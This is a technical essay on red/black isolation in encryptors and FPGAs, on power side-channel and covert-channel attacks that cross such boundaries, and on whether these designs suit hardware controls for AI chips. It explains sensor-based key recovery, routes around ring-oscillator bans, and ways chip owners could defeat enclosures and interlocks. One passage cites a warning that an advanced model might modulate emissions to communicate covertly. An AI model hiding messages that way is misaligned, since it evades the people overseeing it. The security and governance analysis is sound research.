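An alarm stops the output but normally leaves the keys in place, so that the operator can fix the fault and resume. Federal Standard 1027 requires the equipment to erase its unencrypted keys automatically if someone opens the case, and to let an operator erase them by hand. The standard requires locks on key loading, alarm resets and several other controls, but not on the erase control, since an operator whose station is being overrun may not have time to unlock it. To erase the keys on the KG-84, the operator pulls out a switch and pushes it down. Unplugging the device does not erase them, because a battery preserves them when the power fails.

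Erasure also keeps a captured encryptor from exposing traffic that the enemy has already recorded, unless another copy of the keys survives somewhere.

The same standard allows a bypass mode that sends plaintext when the cipher has failed, as long as the bypass control is locked. This weakens the protection, but sending a warning may sometimes matter more to a commander than keeping it secret. The arrangement is reasonable because the person who can open the lock is also the one whose secrets are at risk.

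## Red and black circuits on one chip

Besides running red and black programs on one processor, designers have put red and black circuits side by side on one chip, where both work at the same time. The reasons are mostly practical. A military aircraft must stay light, so it cannot carry a separate device for every function. *Moats and Drawbridges* (Huffmire, Brotherton and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a single device that processes both sensitive targeting data and less sensitive maintenance data. EEJournal (2010) gives size, weight, power and cost as the reasons for combining the several chips of an encryptor into one.

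In exchange, the designer gives up much of the physical isolation and easy inspection that separate boxes allow. Two boxes can stand half a meter apart with metal between them, and each can have its own filtered power converter. Two regions of a chip are a small fraction of a millimeter apart, usually share a power supply, and always share the same piece of silicon. Rushby's inspector could confirm that only four wires connected the boxes, but the wires on a chip are too small and numerous to inspect by eye, so the inspector has to rely on software to find them.

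### Fences of unused logic

The main public example uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA is a grid of small logic blocks with boxes of switches between them. A file called the bitstream sets every switch to determine which wires are joined. According to Huffmire and colleagues, the wiring and switches take up about 90% of the silicon. The layout software arranges the circuit for speed, which often leaves its functions intertwined. One wrong switch setting could then join a red wire to a black one.

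Xilinx, an FPGA maker now owned by AMD, worked with the NSA on a way to prevent this. After a security analysis of its Virtex-4 chips, Xilinx (2007) announced the result as the first single-chip cryptographic system based on an FPGA. According to a Xilinx product brief, the method came from military radios that separated red and black processing within one device.

In this method, the isolation design flow, the designer gives each function its own region of the chip and leaves a fence between regions. FPGAkey's tutorial *Isolation Design Flow* defines a fence as a set of unused tiles (units of the grid) with no logic or routing. Signals that have to cross the fence, such as plaintext on its way to the cipher, may use only wires that the designer has declared. These wires run from one region to the other without passing through a switch in the fence.

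A separate program then checks the design. According to AMD's *Isolation Design Flow*, designers run it once on the planned regions and pin assignments and again on the finished layout. The pins matter because a fence inside the chip is of little use if a red pin and a black pin touch outside the chip. Because the checker is separate, it may catch errors caused by a bug in the layout software, although both programs come from the same company.

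The fence is meant to satisfy a fault analysis. AMD's *Isolation Design Flow for Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoCs and UltraScale+ FPGAs* (2023) calls the goal "single-fault hardware isolation". Suppose radiation flips one configuration bit at the edge of the red region, so that a switch connects a red wire to one leading out of the region. Without a fence, the next tile could be black, and plaintext would reach it. The fence puts an empty tile there with all its switches open, so plaintext can go no further unless a second fault closes one of them. The NSA completed such an analysis for the later Virtex-5Q chips. According to EEJournal, the analysis confirmed that regions could be isolated from each other after an accidental or intentional failure.

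A fault analysis shows whether a broken part could join red to black, but not whether a working chip leaks. US inspectors require 5 centimeters between most red and black cables, hundreds of times the width of a one-tile fence, and the fence has no shielding.

The regions may also depend on shared parts. AMD's *Lab Design Overview* describes an example with a processor in one region and two copies of a function and a circuit that compares their results in three others. The processor supplies the clocks and resets for all three, so the design has the same weakness as duplicated cipher units on one clock, regardless of the fences around the regions.

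In the Xilinx blog post *Develop fail-safe single-chip solutions to high-assurance, physical security design problems*, Leibson (2016) argued that designers do not strictly need several devices for "absolute isolation", because the tools can make modules on one chip provably separate. The claim is fair for connections, which the checker can trace, but too strong if "absolute" includes everything the modules share.

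### Moats and drawbridges

Huffmire and colleagues developed a similar scheme in academic research and measured its overhead. They surround a function with a "moat", a band of disabled switch boxes. The moat's width matters because FPGA wires come in several lengths. On the Virtex chips they considered, a wire could span one, two or six logic blocks, or an entire row or column. A six-block wire can cross a two-block moat without touching any switch inside it.

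An inspector therefore has to confirm that a moat of width w completely surrounds the function and that the function uses no wire longer than w. The inspector can do both checks without understanding what the function does. This is the scheme's main attraction, since the function may be a large design bought from a supplier whom nobody fully trusts.

A wide moat wastes space, but a narrow one requires short wires, which send signals through more switches and so add delay. Huffmire and colleagues measured this by laying out 20 standard test circuits. Without wires of six blocks or more, the circuits took up 14.9% more area on average, and their slowest paths took 18.9% longer. The moat's own area is additional. A two-block moat around a square region of 20 by 20 blocks takes up 24² − 20² = 176 blocks, or 44% of the region's area. Around a region of 100 by 100 blocks, it takes up 816 blocks,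 or about 8%. Moats therefore take up proportionally much less area around a few large functions than around many small ones, and a red/black division needs only a few.

A drawbridge is a permitted connection across a moat. The designer lists the functions, their positions and the allowed connections. A program then traces every wire through the finished bitstream and reports any connection that is not on the list. AMD's checker examines the routed layout, one step before the bitstream. Checking the bitstream is better in principle because no later tool can add a connection, but FPGA makers keep much of its format secret, so outsiders may need the maker's help to check it.

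Huffmire, Brotherton and colleagues built a red/black system on one FPGA, described in *Designing Secure Systems on Reconfigurable Hardware* (2008). The red processor was connected to a fingerprint reader and the black one to an Ethernet port. To save space, the two shared a memory and an AES encryption circuit. A monitor on the shared bus restricted each processor to its own part of the memory and let only one use the AES circuit at a time.

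This sharing creates a covert channel that moats cannot block. The red processor can take and release the AES circuit in a pattern, and the black processor can detect the pattern by requesting the circuit repeatedly and noting when it is unavailable. A fixed schedule closes the channel by giving each processor its turn whether or not it has anything to encrypt, but this leaves the circuit idle during unused turns. Another option is to add a second AES circuit, which takes up more chip area.

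A moat disconnects signal wires, but the power supply wires still run to both sides of it. Huffmire and colleagues listed power consumption among the shared resources that could carry a covert channel, and they left automatic detection of covert and side channels to future work.

### Measuring voltage from inside the chip

An attacker can build a voltage sensor out of ordinary FPGA logic. The simplest is a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters. Each inverter flips a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, so the signal comes back reversed after every trip and the loop never settles. The logic slows down when the supply voltage falls, so an attacker can track the voltage by using a counter to record how many times the loop switches.

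Suppose the red region briefly draws an extra 0.1 amperes through a shared supply path with an impedance of one milliohm. The voltage falls by 0.1 millivolts, or one part in 10,000 on a one-volt supply. A ring oscillator in the black region that normally runs at 200 MHz slows by roughly the same proportion, so in a millisecond it completes about 20 fewer cycles than its usual 200,000. The difference is small, but the attacker can repeat the measurement and average the results.

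In 2018, Zhao and Suh used ring oscillators in this way to attack circuits for AES and RSA, another common cipher, elsewhere on the same FPGA. Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer (2020) report in *C3APSULe* that the attack worked even when the attacker's and victim's circuits were physically isolated from each other, which is close to a direct test of a fence.

Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues (2018), in *An Inside Job*, used a faster type of sensor. It sends a pulse down a chain of logic elements and records how far the pulse has traveled by the next clock tick. The pulse travels less far when the voltage is lower. With several of these sensors, they recovered the key from a cipher circuit on the same chip. No signal wires connected the sensors to the cipher, so a program that traces wires would have found nothing wrong.

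Such an attack recovers a key from voltage measurements by guessing a small part of the key at a time. The current that a cipher circuit draws depends partly on how many of its bits change at each step. For AES with a 128-bit key, the attacker guesses the value of one of the 16 key bytes, uses known ciphertexts to work out how many bits would have changed if the guess were right, and compares this with the measured voltages. With enough measurements, the correct guess fits best. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the whole key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, not 2¹²⁸. In an encryptor, the black region has all the ciphertexts that the attack needs, because it transmits them.

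A fence does help against leaks that occur only between nearby wires. Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Eguro (2016), in *Leaky Wires*, found that a long FPGA wire carrying a 1 slightly speeds up signals on an unconnected wire next to it. They used this effect to send up to 6,000 bits a second and reproduced it on three families of Xilinx chips. The wires must be adjacent, so a fence of unused tiles should remove most of the effect, except perhaps where declared wires cross the fence side by side.

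### Separate dies and separate boards

Some large FPGAs consist of several pieces of silicon, or dies, on a common base inside one package. Putting the red and black circuits on separate dies is a compromise between using one chip and two, but data can still pass between the dies because the base distributes power to both. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020), a survey, describes a covert channel between two such dies that carried more than 4.6 million bits a second. Researchers have reached 8 million bits a second within a single die.

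Separate chips on one circuit board can also leak. In *Remote Inter-Chip Power Analysis Side-Channel Attacks at Board-Level* (2018), Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues put their sensors on one FPGA and attacked RSA and AES circuits on another chip, again without any communication between the two. The result has limited generality because the chips shared a voltage regulator and, as Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer point out, the board was designed for side-channel research.

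Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer used ordinary boards, each with its own regulator, that had only a computer's power supply unit in common. One FPGA signaled by switching thousands of ring oscillators on and off, which lowered the 12-volt supply by about 18 millivolts. A simple sensor on the second board could not detect this, because that board's regulator kept the chip's voltage steady. They therefore added extra ring oscillators to the receiving chip to put its regulator under stress. They counted the sensor's cycles with this extra load off (D) and on (E), and used the difference

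Δ = D − E.

When the 12-volt supply drops, the regulator compensates less well for the load and Δ rises. To send a 1, the transmitter was on for one period and off for the next, and to send a 0, it did the reverse. The receiver decoded each bit by checking which period had the larger Δ. In one experiment, this method recovered over 98% of transmissions, while the plain cycle count recovered 53%, hardly better than guessing.

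The channel worked in both directions between every pair of the four boards tested, with 79% to 100% accuracy. The 1,300-watt power supply generally leaked more clearly than the 850-watt one. Running heavy workloads on an ordinary processor or on Nvidia graphics cards also sent signals. The graphics cards nominally sent two bits a second to the faster-reading boards, excluding three-second pauses while the load settled.

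Shared heat carries information much more slowly. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) describes a channel in which one user heats an FPGA and the next user measures the remaining heat.

| Sender and receiver | What they share | Highest rate reported | Time to send a 256-bit key | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions of one FPGA | On-chip power | 8 million bits/s | 32 microseconds | *Security of Cloud FPGAs* |
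| Two dies in one package | Power through the common base | More than 4.6 million bits/s | Under 56 microseconds | *Security of Cloud FPGAs* |
| Two neighboring wires | Closeness | 6,000 bits/s | 0.04 seconds | *Leaky Wires* |
| Two FPGA boards | Power supply unit | About 6 bits/s | 42 seconds | *C3APSULe* |
| Successive users of one FPGA | Heat | Under 15 bits/hour | Over 17 hours | *C3APSULe* |

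These are all covert channels, in which the sender cooperates. A red circuit designed to leak could use them, but a circuit not designed to leak would leak less, and an attacker would have to recover the key from it, as Schellenberg and colleagues did. The researchers also measured these rates in laboratories, where they controlled both the sender and the receiver.

A shared clock can carry signals if one side can change its speed. Many processors change speed with their workload, and a program on one core can detect when another core's activity has slowed its own. Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer put the capacity of channels based on power management inside processors at 20 to 120 bits a second. Giving each side a fixed clock removes this channel. Coupling through the silicon is harder to deal with, because silicon conducts slightly and small currents can spread through it from one region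 to another. Such coupling can carry signals beyond the chip, as it did in the Bluetooth chip whose radio broadcast its processor's noise.

### Defenses against the shared supply

Banning the sensors is only a partial defense. Amazon does not allow designs with simple ring oscillators on the FPGAs it rents out, but an attacker can get past the check by putting a storage element into the loop. The channel between boards was still more than 95% accurate with these modified oscillators. A check for loops would also miss the pulse sensor, which has none.

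Unlike a cloud company, an encryptor's owner decides what goes into the black region and can leave sensors out. But the supply voltage also shifts the timing of ordinary black outputs, so red information could still leave on the line. An eavesdropper can put the sensor at the other end.

Masking is meant to remove the leak at its source. The circuit splits each secret bit s into a random bit a and a second bit b = s ⊕ a, and processes the two separately. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is, so measuring the power that either one draws would reveal nothing about s. But the two share a power supply, so an attacker can measure their total. Suppose a 1 draws one unit of current and a 0 draws none. If s is 0, the two bits are equal and the total is either 0 or 2. If s is 1, they differ and the total is always 1. The average is 1 in both cases, but the total varies only when s is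 0, and an attacker with enough measurements can detect the difference. Masking therefore makes the attack harder, often much harder, but not impossible. Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer add that masked circuits on FPGAs still leak because of variations in how the tools place and route them.

Adding noise has a similar limit, since the attacker can average more measurements. Noise can still be enough if the device changes its key often, because the attacker has to start again with each new key.

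Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer think it is better to stop the receiver from measuring the leak, for example by giving each board a fully separate power supply. The signal would then have to pass through two converters and the building's wiring. The designer of a custom chip could similarly give red and black regions separate supply pins and regulators, although the silicon and usually the ground would still connect them. The buyer of a finished FPGA has to accept its existing supply network.

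Later work has not settled the matter. *Securing Cloud FPGAs Against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (2023) studies a single AES circuit, which is typical of the field because a defense often has to fit the circuit it protects. Meanwhile, attacks have spread to other targets. *Power Side-Channel Evaluation using Multi-FPGA Systems* (2026) cites remote power attacks on an AI accelerator built in an FPGA and, in work from 2026, on the paths that connect a processor's caches.

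### Checking a design before manufacture

A designer can correct an FPGA by loading a new bitstream, but a mistake in a custom chip is permanent. Engineers therefore simulate custom designs extensively before sending them to a factory. Ordinary simulation mostly tests whether the chip does what it should, so to verify isolation, engineers must also check that it never does certain things, such as letting the black processor read red memory.

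*Verifying Hardware Resource Isolation through Mandatory Access Control Policy* (Nokes, Amberiadis and colleagues at NIST, 2026) applies a method from secure operating systems to hardware. It divides the hardware into subjects, which make requests, and objects, such as memory regions and peripherals, which receive them. A fixed policy defines what each subject may do to each object. During simulation, a checking program compares each request with the policy and reports a violation if the hardware allows a request that the policy forbids.

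Nokes and colleagues tried this on three processor cores that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. The method found six isolation failures and added less than 10% to the simulation time. The researchers had planted three of these failures, and two others were already known. The sixth was new, which is good evidence that the method finds mistakes that other checks miss. But simulation covers only the requests that somebody thought to generate. A 64-bit address alone has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take over 580,000 years. A simulation that finds no failures is therefore weaker evidence of isolation than a proof like the one for the seL4 kernel.

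Another method marks every bit that depends on a secret and follows the marks through the simulated circuit. If a secret bit enters an AND gate whose other input is 0, the output is 0 regardless, and a precise tool leaves it unmarked. An exclusive-or gate always passes the mark on. The ciphertext comes out marked because it depends on the plaintext, so the designer has to tell the tool to accept it. This is convenient for a red/black chip, because the designer should need such exceptions only at the cipher and any header bypass.

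Correct hardware can also have the wrong access permissions, because firmware often sets them when the chip starts. This is partly why Xilinx licensed a tool from Tortuga Logic that tests firmware and hardware together.

Like Rushby's proof, all of these checks leave out physical leakage, so they would pass a chip with Schellenberg's sensors on it. Engineers can estimate power leakage before manufacture by measuring it while the design runs on FPGAs, but the finished chip will have a different supply network, so somebody still has to measure the chip itself.

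A single die can therefore provide strong logical separation, which a designer can check in detail before anyone uses the chip. However, its power supply limits its electrical separation. Moving the black side to another die in the same package barely changes the reported leakage rate, while moving it to another board with its own regulator cuts the rate by a factor of about 750,000. Even then, a sender could leak a key in under a minute.

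## Whether the red/black argument carries over to AI chips

An encryptor's designer knows from the start that the owner's messages and the keys protecting them are red. For AI chips, the designer of the controller has to choose what to treat as red, because the chip's owner and the verifier both have secrets to protect, partly from each other.

### Three candidates for red

| What is red | Who must not read it | Where the boundary runs | The chip owner's side |
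|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's data and model weights | Thieves and foreign spies | Around the accelerators or the whole data center | Red |
| The controller's keys, rules and records | The chip's owner | Around the controller alone | Black |
| Anything the verifier has no right to learn | The verifier | Across the controller's reporting line | Red |

The operator's data and weights are the closest match to military plaintext. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for AI developers who expect attacks by states, requires racks for systems that process protected weights to provide 100 dB of shielding from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, which weakens a field by a factor of 100,000. The US Air Force asks for only 50 dB in a shielded room. The standard also warns that an advanced model might deliberately modulate a machine's emissions to communicate. If red means only the operator's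 secrets, an ordinary link encryptor on each connection would protect them in transit, but it would not restrict the owner, who holds the keys and works on the red side.

If the controller's secrets are red, the owner is on the black side. An owner who could read the key that signs compliance statements could sign false ones on any computer. The controller may also have to hide which checks it is about to make. Petrie and Aarne describe a low-overhead way to authenticate traffic in which only randomly chosen blocks carry a real check value, and an owner who knew which blocks those were could alter the rest. The controller's rules and records are less clearly red. The flexHEG designers want to publish the rules so that every party can inspect them, and the owner already knows how they have used the chip, so the danger is that the owner will change the rules or records, not read them.

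*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) protects the operator against the verifier as well. The verifier receives only hashes, short fingerprints computed from the data center's traffic. In flexHEG, the verifier would receive a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X operations". Encryption cannot keep the verifier from learning too much, because the verifier has to read the statement. The crossing therefore needs something like Rushby's censor, and even a correct answer releases some information. A verifier who could keep asking with new values of X would halve the possible range of the operation count each time, narrowing it about a thousandfold in ten answers.

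The wire that carries weights from the accelerator to the controller has a different role under each of these choices. If the operator's data are red, it is a red line between two red devices. If the controller's keys are red, the wire crosses the red/black boundary, and the designer has to consider what can travel along it in either direction. If red means whatever the verifier may not learn, the wire is again a red line, but the controller is hybrid equipment with an output to an adversary.

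### Secrecy and trust

Red/black separation protects confidentiality by keeping red information from flowing out. A chip control also needs integrity, so untrusted input must not alter the controller. Computer scientists wrote separate rules for these two goals in the 1970s. Under the Bell–LaPadula rule for confidentiality, a program may not read data more secret than its clearance or write to a less secret place. Under the Biba rule for integrity, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to a more trustworthy place.

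The controller breaks both rules in its ordinary work. It reads the weights and then reports to a verifier who has no clearance for them. It also reads data from an accelerator that runs the owner's programs, and the owner may be trying to corrupt the controller. An encryptor breaks both rules too, but it can check each exception mechanically, since outgoing data must be ciphertext and incoming data must have a valid MAC. Neither test is enough for the controller. The verifier needs a readable report, and a valid MAC on the accelerator's data shows only that the accelerator sent it, not that it describes the accelerator's work accurately.

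The red/black distinction is therefore separate from the distinction between trusted and untrusted. A published rule file is black, but the controller relies on it. The operator's training data are red, but someone could have deliberately malformed them to crash the controller. The signing key is both secret and trusted, and a packet from the internet is neither. The two distinctions are easy to confuse in encryptors because an owner's secrets and trusted equipment are usually in the same guarded room. But even in encryptors, red doesn't always mean trusted, since Rushby designed his to withstand a malicious program on the red side.

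Davidad's *flexHEG* adds availability to confidentiality and integrity as a design goal. A controller could keep every secret, reject every false input and still wrongly shut down the owner's chips. Red/black separation doesn't protect against this, because its purpose is to prevent leaks, and a line that has stopped working meets that requirement.

### The argument in four premises

The case for using an encryptor's design in a chip control rests on four premises:

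1. The designer can gather everything that needs protection on one side of a boundary.
2. The designer can list every crossing and make each one pass through the controller.
3. Neither side can read or alter the controller through shared power, clock or management lines.
4. Possession of the device does not open a way around the controller.

If all four were true, the owner could not get data into or out of the accelerator except through the controller, just as plaintext can leave a headquarters only through the cipher.

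### Gathering what needs protection

The first premise holds well for the controller's own secrets, because they are small. A signing key is typically a few hundred or a few thousand bits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a running tally of the operations performed by a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes. A small processor with its own memory could hold both, and the accelerator would never need access to them.

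Evidence of what the chip has done is harder to gather, because it comes from the accelerator. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that they might not be able to fully trust an accelerator's reports if its design is secret or too complicated to check. They expected to rely at least on the data passing through the controller and on the controller's own clock.

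The controller has to read the operator's secrets, so a boundary cannot separate it from them. The flexHEG design in effect uses two nested boundaries. The outer one, the enclosure, keeps the weights and the controller's keys away from outsiders, while the inner one keeps the keys away from the owner's programs. So the premise is true if the designer may use two boundaries. But the inner boundary has no cipher, and the accelerator and controller constantly exchange readable data across it.

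### Calculations that cross no link

The second premise faces a difficulty unrelated to the number of crossings or how fast the controller must read them. A chip control often needs to check what the chip calculates, and computation inside an accelerator need not appear on any link. Encryptors avoid this difficulty because they do not need to check what the red computers calculate, as long as the results leave only as ciphertext.

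Suppose an owner loads a program into an H100 and takes out a one-word answer 24 hours later. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, the chip can perform up to 1.7 × 10²⁰ simple operations in that time. The interlock inspects every bit that goes in or out, but if the owner has disguised the program, those bits may reveal very little about what the program did.

Cankaya and colleagues monitor only the data center's outside connections and leave secret work inside it to other checks. They expect some leaks to remain, the largest in the AI model's own answers. Rounding differs slightly between runs, so a later replay has to tolerate some deviations, and an operator can hide data in them. The researchers estimate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. Making the calculations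 exactly repeatable could close most of this leak. Other leaks are much smaller. For example, an operator could send at most about 1,000 bits a day by choosing when a response breaks off and blaming faulty hardware. A page of 2,000 characters would take 16 days at that rate. So even if exact replay prevented the theft of a model, a short answer to an important question could still get out.

One reply is that the most worrying work is too big for one chip, so its data have to cross links that a controller can watch. This is a good reply for now, but it depends on how models are trained. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that better techniques for decentralized training could make limits on communication less effective.

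Petrie and Aarne would also have the developer declare each operation, so that the guarantee processor could recompute a random sample. If 1% of the declared results are false, 300 checks will find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This is a strong test of the declared work, but it does not rule out other work alongside it. Petrie and Aarne concede that the checks become difficult if the accelerator has internal state that the controller cannot read or trust. The controller could compare the declared operations with the time they took, but large training runs commonly reach less than half of an accelerator's theoretical speed, so timing alone would leave much of the chip's capacity unaccounted for.

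*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the control inside the chip instead. Many small security blocks would sit on its computing and data paths, and the chip could calculate only with a valid license. This would control the calculation directly, but it would not limit what the owner runs on a licensed chip. The chip's designer would also have to build the blocks in, whereas an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box.

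The second premise is therefore plausible for data but false for computation. An interlock could block an undisguised copy of a model or keep unapproved accelerators out of a cluster, but it could not verify from the links alone that a chip had done only what its owner declared.

### Power, clocks and management lines

The third premise has to cover interference as well as leaks. An encryptor's owner wants its power supply to be steady, but the owner of a controlled chip, who likewise supplies its power, may have a reason to disturb it. Petrie and Aarne note that a voltage disturbance at the right moment can make a device accept unauthorized firmware. A common defense is to repeat important steps and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors and following the majority. But as the KW-37 showed, majority voting depends on the processors failing independently,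 and a disturbance on a shared supply could affect all three at once.

The controller's clock matters because some rules depend on time. If a license expires after three months, an owner who could slow the clock could extend the license. The controller could count the chip's working cycles instead, but then the owner could leave chips idle and save the allowance for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest that usage reports might reveal this. A clock inside the enclosure with its own battery would be harder to manipulate, though the designer would still have to protect it against extreme temperatures and other interference.

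Management circuits can have very broad access. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia accelerator reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processor cores for management, and some of them can reach everything in the chip, including its memory controllers. The manufacturer has to sign the firmware for these cores, which should keep the owner from replacing it. But the control then depends on the manufacturer and on any government that can compel it.

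Changing keys often is a good defense against an eavesdropper who averages many measurements, but it is difficult for a controller. The verifier recognizes each chip by its signing key, so that key may have to last for years. The designer can limit how often the controller uses the key and mask the circuit that uses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites experience with smart cards and payment terminals, where such defenses take up chip area, power and design effort, and finds that current proposals do not account for this overhead.

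Some flaws may also be deliberate. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing an interlock could build in electrical coupling that is exploitable under specific conditions. A program that traces wires would not find this coupling, and an ordinary leakage test would miss it if the conditions were unusual enough. Only measurements of a finished device can establish the third premise, and the existing flexHEG prototype is not an interlock.

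### When the holder is the adversary

Encryptors usually operate in guarded places, among people who want them to work. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has historically protected the user's privacy, but that for a control on AI chips "the users themselves could be attackers". This is the biggest difference between encryptors and AI chips, and it makes the fourth premise the weakest.

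Distance does not protect an AI chip, because the attacker controls the space around it. An enemy who seizes a KG-84 gets one device, and its operator may already have erased the keys, but the owner of 10,000 controlled chips has working keys in all of them and can ruin a hundred while learning how to open the rest. O'Gara and colleagues report falling prices for electron microscopes that can image a chip's circuits and for ion-beam machines that can alter them, although the circuits are getting smaller and more complex.

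An attacker may not need the keys, because connecting the accelerator to a network without going through the interlock would also defeat the control. A locked bypass can be acceptable in an encryptor because the owner has little reason to send secrets around the cipher, but a dishonest owner of a controlled chip would want to use the bypass.

In 2025, researchers with physical access defeated protected-computing features that chipmakers were selling. Petrie and Aarne had noted in April of that year that Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The defeats show that a feature already built into a chip may not be enough when the owner is the adversary. They do not show that every enclosure will fail, because these features were mostly meant to protect a cloud customer from other software and from dishonest staff.

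### The secure enclosure

The main reply to this objection is that sealing the accelerator and controller together makes possession less useful. O'Gara and colleagues call an enclosure tamper-evident if it only shows that an attack happened, and tamper-respondent if it reacts to one. They reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker has the budget to defeat.

A tamper-respondent enclosure needs constant power, even during shipping, or an attacker could wait until its sensors stop working. A physically unclonable function avoids this by deriving a key from small manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Cutting the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. But deriving the key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in roughly a millisecond, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two. The key must also protect something the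 accelerator needs, such as its firmware, and one employee who leaked that firmware could undo the protection on every chip.

To prevent further use of the chip, the tamper response has to destroy more than keys. One option is to spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the accelerator. These tiny components connect permanently when they receive a high voltage, and designers can arrange the circuits so that these connections disable the chip. Manufacturers have to include antifuses from the start, but for an existing chip, the enclosure could contain charged capacitors that burn out critical parts. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

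False alarms then become expensive. If each enclosure in a cluster of 100,000 triggered by mistake once in a hundred years, the owner would lose about 1,000 accelerators a year, or nearly three a day. Making the sensors less sensitive would save chips but also help attackers.

Heat is another constraint. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues calculated that a copper wall two centimeters thick over a 700-watt chip would keep the chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall. This is probably tolerable, but newer chips produce more heat. Liquid cooling can carry it away, although the pipes must either go through the wall or pass their heat to a second loop outside. A larger enclosure is easier to fit around existing equipment, but breaking into one that held a whole NVL72 rack would expose 72 accelerators.

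The best evidence that enclosures can work comes from devices that protect cryptographic keys. The US standard for them is FIPS 140, the successor to Federal Standard 1027. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with its highest rating in April 2025 and knew of no public break of any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. This is only modest evidence that the products can resist states, which would not publish a successful break. The products also protect keys, not AI models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts ranked designing and building a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth in importance among priorities for AI security.

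Secrecy may be part of why the key-protecting devices have held up. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how the rated products resist tampering, and they think the manufacturers probably rely partly on keeping their methods secret. Rival states could hardly keep the design of an enclosure secret when both have to inspect it, so it would have to withstand attackers who knew the design.

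In their flexHEG proposal, Petrie and colleagues call for enclosures that can resist even highly motivated states, but they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. In August 2024, they thought it unclear whether states could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states likely could, though the cost per device remained hard to estimate. So by its proponents' assessment, the fourth premise is probably false when a state attacks today's enclosures.

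### Inspection and deterrence

An enclosure does not have to be unbreakable if breaking it costs an attacker more than the attack is worth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it economically implausible, even for very capable attackers, to probe or edit thousands of chips one by one. It regards a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture as the more serious threat, because it would affect a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne, however, expect that a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of experts to work out how to disable the controls, then set up a routine process for doing so.

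It is hard to decide between these views without knowing the cost per chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. Those cards had no enclosure to defeat, but the example suggests people will rework hardware in bulk when AI chips are scarce enough. A flaw in the controller's firmware would be worse, because the owner could exploit it on every chip without opening any.

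Inspection works well against large-scale tampering. Suppose a state has tampered with 1% of its 100,000 chips, and inspectors examine 300 at random. If they recognize tampering whenever they see it, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. But if the state has tampered with only ten chips, the same inspection has a 3% chance of finding one, and inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 chips to have a 95% chance.

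Ten chips could be enough for some purposes. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a few compromised devices could pass combined training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Stealing a model might take only one chip. Inspectors may also miss tampering. Petrie and Aarne note that people reportedly defeated some Cold War seals. Cameras and several different seals on each enclosure would make undetected tampering harder.

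Deterrence adds to inspection because a cheat who must not be caught has to worry about even a small risk of detection. In a company, any employee involved could report the tampering. A state can keep secrets better and assign more specialists, but it still has to worry about foreign intelligence agencies and defectors. Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement whose imperfect verification still made cheating harder, but it is a poor example because it has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after joining it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses a better model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose nuclear inspectors rely on tampering leaving evidence that they can find later.

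None of this deters a state that has decided to break the agreement openly. Only a tamper response could stop such a state from using the chips without restriction, and it would have to work against the attackers most likely to defeat it. The fourth premise is therefore much more plausible for verifying a treaty that a state still wants to appear to honor than for enforcing one it has abandoned. For domestic regulation, a tamper-evident enclosure might be enough, because a company has fewer specialists than a state and more to fear from the law.

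Sealing the controller against its owner also means the owner can no longer easily check whether it is passing their secrets to the verifier. The 2024 flexHEG report proposes that the controller send nothing out without the owner's permission and review. The owner can review a readable statement, but a digital signature can contain random-looking bits, and a malicious controller could hide a few bits of the owner's secrets among them. The owner therefore has to trust the sealed controller more than an encryptor's owner has to trust the encryptor, and some designers try to avoid any chip that both parties must trust.

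## A red/black layout for a controller in the network interface

Sealing a server in an enclosure does not determine where the controller should sit or what it should connect to. The layout below illustrates one possible answer. It builds on the flexHEG interlock, but that proposal does not include the division into red and black sides. Red here means the operator's readable data, such as model weights and training results. The controller keeps its own keys in a separate region that neither the operator's programs nor the network can read.

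### Four places for the controller

Petrie and Aarne list four places to put an interlock: on the accelerator's die, on a chiplet (a small separate die) beside it, in the high-bandwidth memory, and in a separate component that relays traffic.

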